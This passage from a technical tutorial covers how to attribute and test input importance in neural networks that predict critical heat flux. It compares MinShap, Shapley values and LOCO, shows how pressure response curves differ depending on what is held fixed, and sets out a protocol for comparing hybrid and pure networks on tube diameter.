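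The hybrid needs more care because its lookup table still uses pressure, mass flux and quality even when one of them is dropped from the learned correction. A small loss of accuracy could just mean that the table already supplies most of the information. Diameter and heated length are easier to compare, as long as the table's value doesn't include an adjustment for tube size.

Zheng and Raskutti (2026), in *MinShap*, address a related problem, which is that an input can have a high Shapley value and still be redundant. Their method replaces Shapley's average over coalitions with the minimum:

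$$\phi_j^{\min}=\min_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{j\}}\bigl[V(S\cup\{j\})-V(S)\bigr]$$

Here $V(S)$ is the accuracy that a model trained on the inputs in $S$ can reach. In their example, $x_1$ affects $x_2$, which affects $x_3$, which affects the outcome, with some noise added at each step. The reduction in squared error when an input joins depends on which others are already known:

| Input that joins | No others known | One other known | Both others known | Shapley average | MinShap minimum |
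|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 1 | 0 after $x_2$, 0 after $x_3$ | 0 | 0.33 | 0 |
| $x_2$ | 2 | 1 after $x_1$, 0 after $x_3$ | 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
| $x_3$ | 3 | 2 after $x_1$, 1 after $x_2$ | 1 | 1.83 | 1 |

All three inputs get Shapley credit, but anyone who knows $x_3$ gains nothing from the other two. MinShap keeps only $x_3$.

Under the method's assumptions, the minimum is zero exactly when removing the input from the full set does not worsen predictions, so in theory MinShap and LOCO select the same inputs. In practice, MinShap has the advantage because LOCO's estimates are noisy. In simulations with 20 inputs and 3,000 rows, LOCO often kept irrelevant inputs. For a mostly linear outcome, the sets it selected in different simulations had an average overlap of 0.71, compared with 0.98 for MinShap. Repeating LOCO on many subsamples brought it to a similar level but took much longer.

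Zheng and Raskutti require that the outcome does not influence any input, but the networks in the running example violate this assumption because experimenters calculate outlet quality from the measured CHF. Heated length might then provide no information about CHF until quality is also known, because the heat balance links the three. Its minimum contribution would be zero, and MinShap would discard it even though removing it raises the error. MinShap would also discard the disturbance in the earlier suppressor example. The inlet set satisfies the assumption.

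The minimum can also mislead when inputs work only in combination, like the two factors in the earlier product example, because it is zero for both. With five inputs, retraining without each input and each linked pair is probably more useful than relying on the minimum.

### Response curves along possible paths

A curve of predicted CHF against pressure shows whether the prediction rises or falls, which none of these scores can show. To draw it, the engineer has to decide what happens to the other inputs as pressure changes.

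With the five usual inputs, the simplest path holds quality, mass flux, diameter and heated length fixed. Another path holds the inlet condition fixed. Quality then has to change, and the engineer must find the heat flux $q$ at which the network agrees with the heat balance:

$$q=f\bigl(D,L,P,G,x\bigr),\qquad x=\frac{h_{\text{in}}+4qL/(GD)-h_f(P)}{h_{fg}(P)}$$

Take a tube 8 mm wide and 1 m long with a mass flux of 2,000 kg/m²s, and an invented network that predicts $4{,}000-5{,}000x$ at 7 MPa and $3{,}600-5{,}000x$ at 15.5 MPa. With Harvey's steam values, the predictions in kilowatts per square metre, rounded to the nearest ten, are:

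| What stays fixed | CHF at 7 MPa | CHF at 15.5 MPa | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlet quality, 0.27 | 2,670 | 2,270 | −400 |
| Inlet enthalpy, 1,000 kJ/kg | 2,670 | 2,990 | +320 |
| Inlet subcooling, 268 kJ/kg | 2,670 | 2,170 | −500 |

The same network predicts that CHF falls with pressure in two cases and rises in the third, where inlet enthalpy is fixed. Fixing inlet enthalpy is nearly the same as fixing inlet temperature, so the water enters further below its boiling point at the higher pressure. Outlet quality drops from 0.27 to 0.12, which raises predicted CHF by more than the higher pressure lowers it.

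The fixed-quality curve shows how a network responds to its pressure input, for example inside a reactor code that supplies the local quality. The fixed-inlet curves predict what an experimenter would see after raising the pressure while holding the inlet temperature or subcooling constant. Gatti's disagreement with a network's pressure trend is hard to judge without knowing which of these trends it concerns.

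Fixing the inlet also makes two networks look more alike. In this example at 7 MPa, if a second network predicts 100 more at every quality, its prediction at the same inlet enthalpy is only about 55 higher, because the higher heat flux produces more steam, which lowers the prediction. Fixed quality is therefore the better starting point for an engineer looking for differences between networks.

Each point on a curve needs a physical check. Rearranging the heat balance gives the inlet subcooling that the point implies:

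$$\Delta h_{\text{in}}=\frac{4qL}{GD}-x\,h_{fg}(P)$$

For water that enters as liquid, this must lie between zero and roughly $h_f$. On the fixed-quality path above, it rises from 268 to 311 kJ/kg, so both ends of the path are possible. The same check works on Kernel SHAP's spliced rows, with the network's prediction as $q$. A row can fail because its inputs are impossible or because the prediction is badly wrong, but a high failure rate is a warning either way.

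Physically possible conditions can still be far from any test, so the plot should mark where measurements exist. Starting curves from many real tests and showing them individually also helps, because an average can hide that a network's prediction rises with pressure in some tubes and falls in others.

### A protocol for the two CHF networks

Suppose the engineer suspects that the hybrid responds more strongly to diameter than the pure network does and worries about using the hybrid for rod bundles.

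1. Write down the claim before looking at any ranking, including the operating range, the output and what stays fixed. Here the output is final CHF in kilowatts per square metre, and the other four inputs stay fixed as diameter changes.
2. Give both networks the same five inputs and the same training data. Hold back some randomly chosen tests and some whole experimental sources.
3. Train 20 networks of each kind. Record their errors on both sets of held-back tests.
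4. Run Kernel SHAP with all 32 coalitions and the same background for every network. Compare the diameter bars with their variation between runs, and explain the difference between the networks test by test.
5. Calculate how many spliced rows fail the subcooling check. Repeat the comparison with pressure and quality as one player, and with conditional values from regression.
6. Plot predicted CHF against diameter for real tests, within the limits of the heat balance.
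7. Retrain both kinds of network without diameter.
8. Repeat steps 4 to 6 on rod-bundle conditions, with a subcooling check that suits the bundle, before saying anything about bundles.

The earlier example had average diameter bars of 120 for five pure networks and 138 for five hybrids, with a standard error of 5.8 for the difference. If the averages and the variation stay the same with 20 networks of each kind, the standard error falls to 2.9, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 12 to 24. If widening the tube from 8 to 12 mm also typically changes the hybrids' predictions by 90 and the pure networks' by 60, both results support the claim.

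Suppose that removing diameter raises both networks' errors on random tests but not on new sources. The hybrids would still respond more strongly to diameter, but diameter would have helped only with laboratories the networks had already seen. The engineer would then have good reason to distrust the stronger response in a bundle.

Each claim needs its own way to fail:

| Claim | Result that would count against it |
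|---|---|
| The hybrid responds more strongly to diameter | The gap between architectures is within the variation between training runs, or the hybrid's curves are no steeper |
| Impossible inputs don't explain the gap | Many spliced rows fail the check, and the gap is absent from the curves through possible conditions |
| Diameter helps predict CHF in new tubes | Retraining without it doesn't raise the error on new sources |
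| The stronger response carries over to bundles | The gap shrinks or reverses on bundle conditions |
| Diameter itself affects CHF | CHF stays the same in experiments that change diameter and control the other conditions |

A smaller gap under the conditional rule is weaker evidence against the claim, because that rule also shares credit among linked inputs. If the marginal and conditional results disagree, a claim about how the networks respond should rest more on the response curves.

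The engineer should report the bar heights, signed differences, flip rates and curves, along with the value function, the background data, the steam tables and the limits used in the subcooling check. The report should also include any test results that count against the claim. In this example, the finding would read: "Across 20 training runs, the hybrids responded more strongly than the pure networks to diameter in tubes, but diameter did not improve predictions for new experimental sources."
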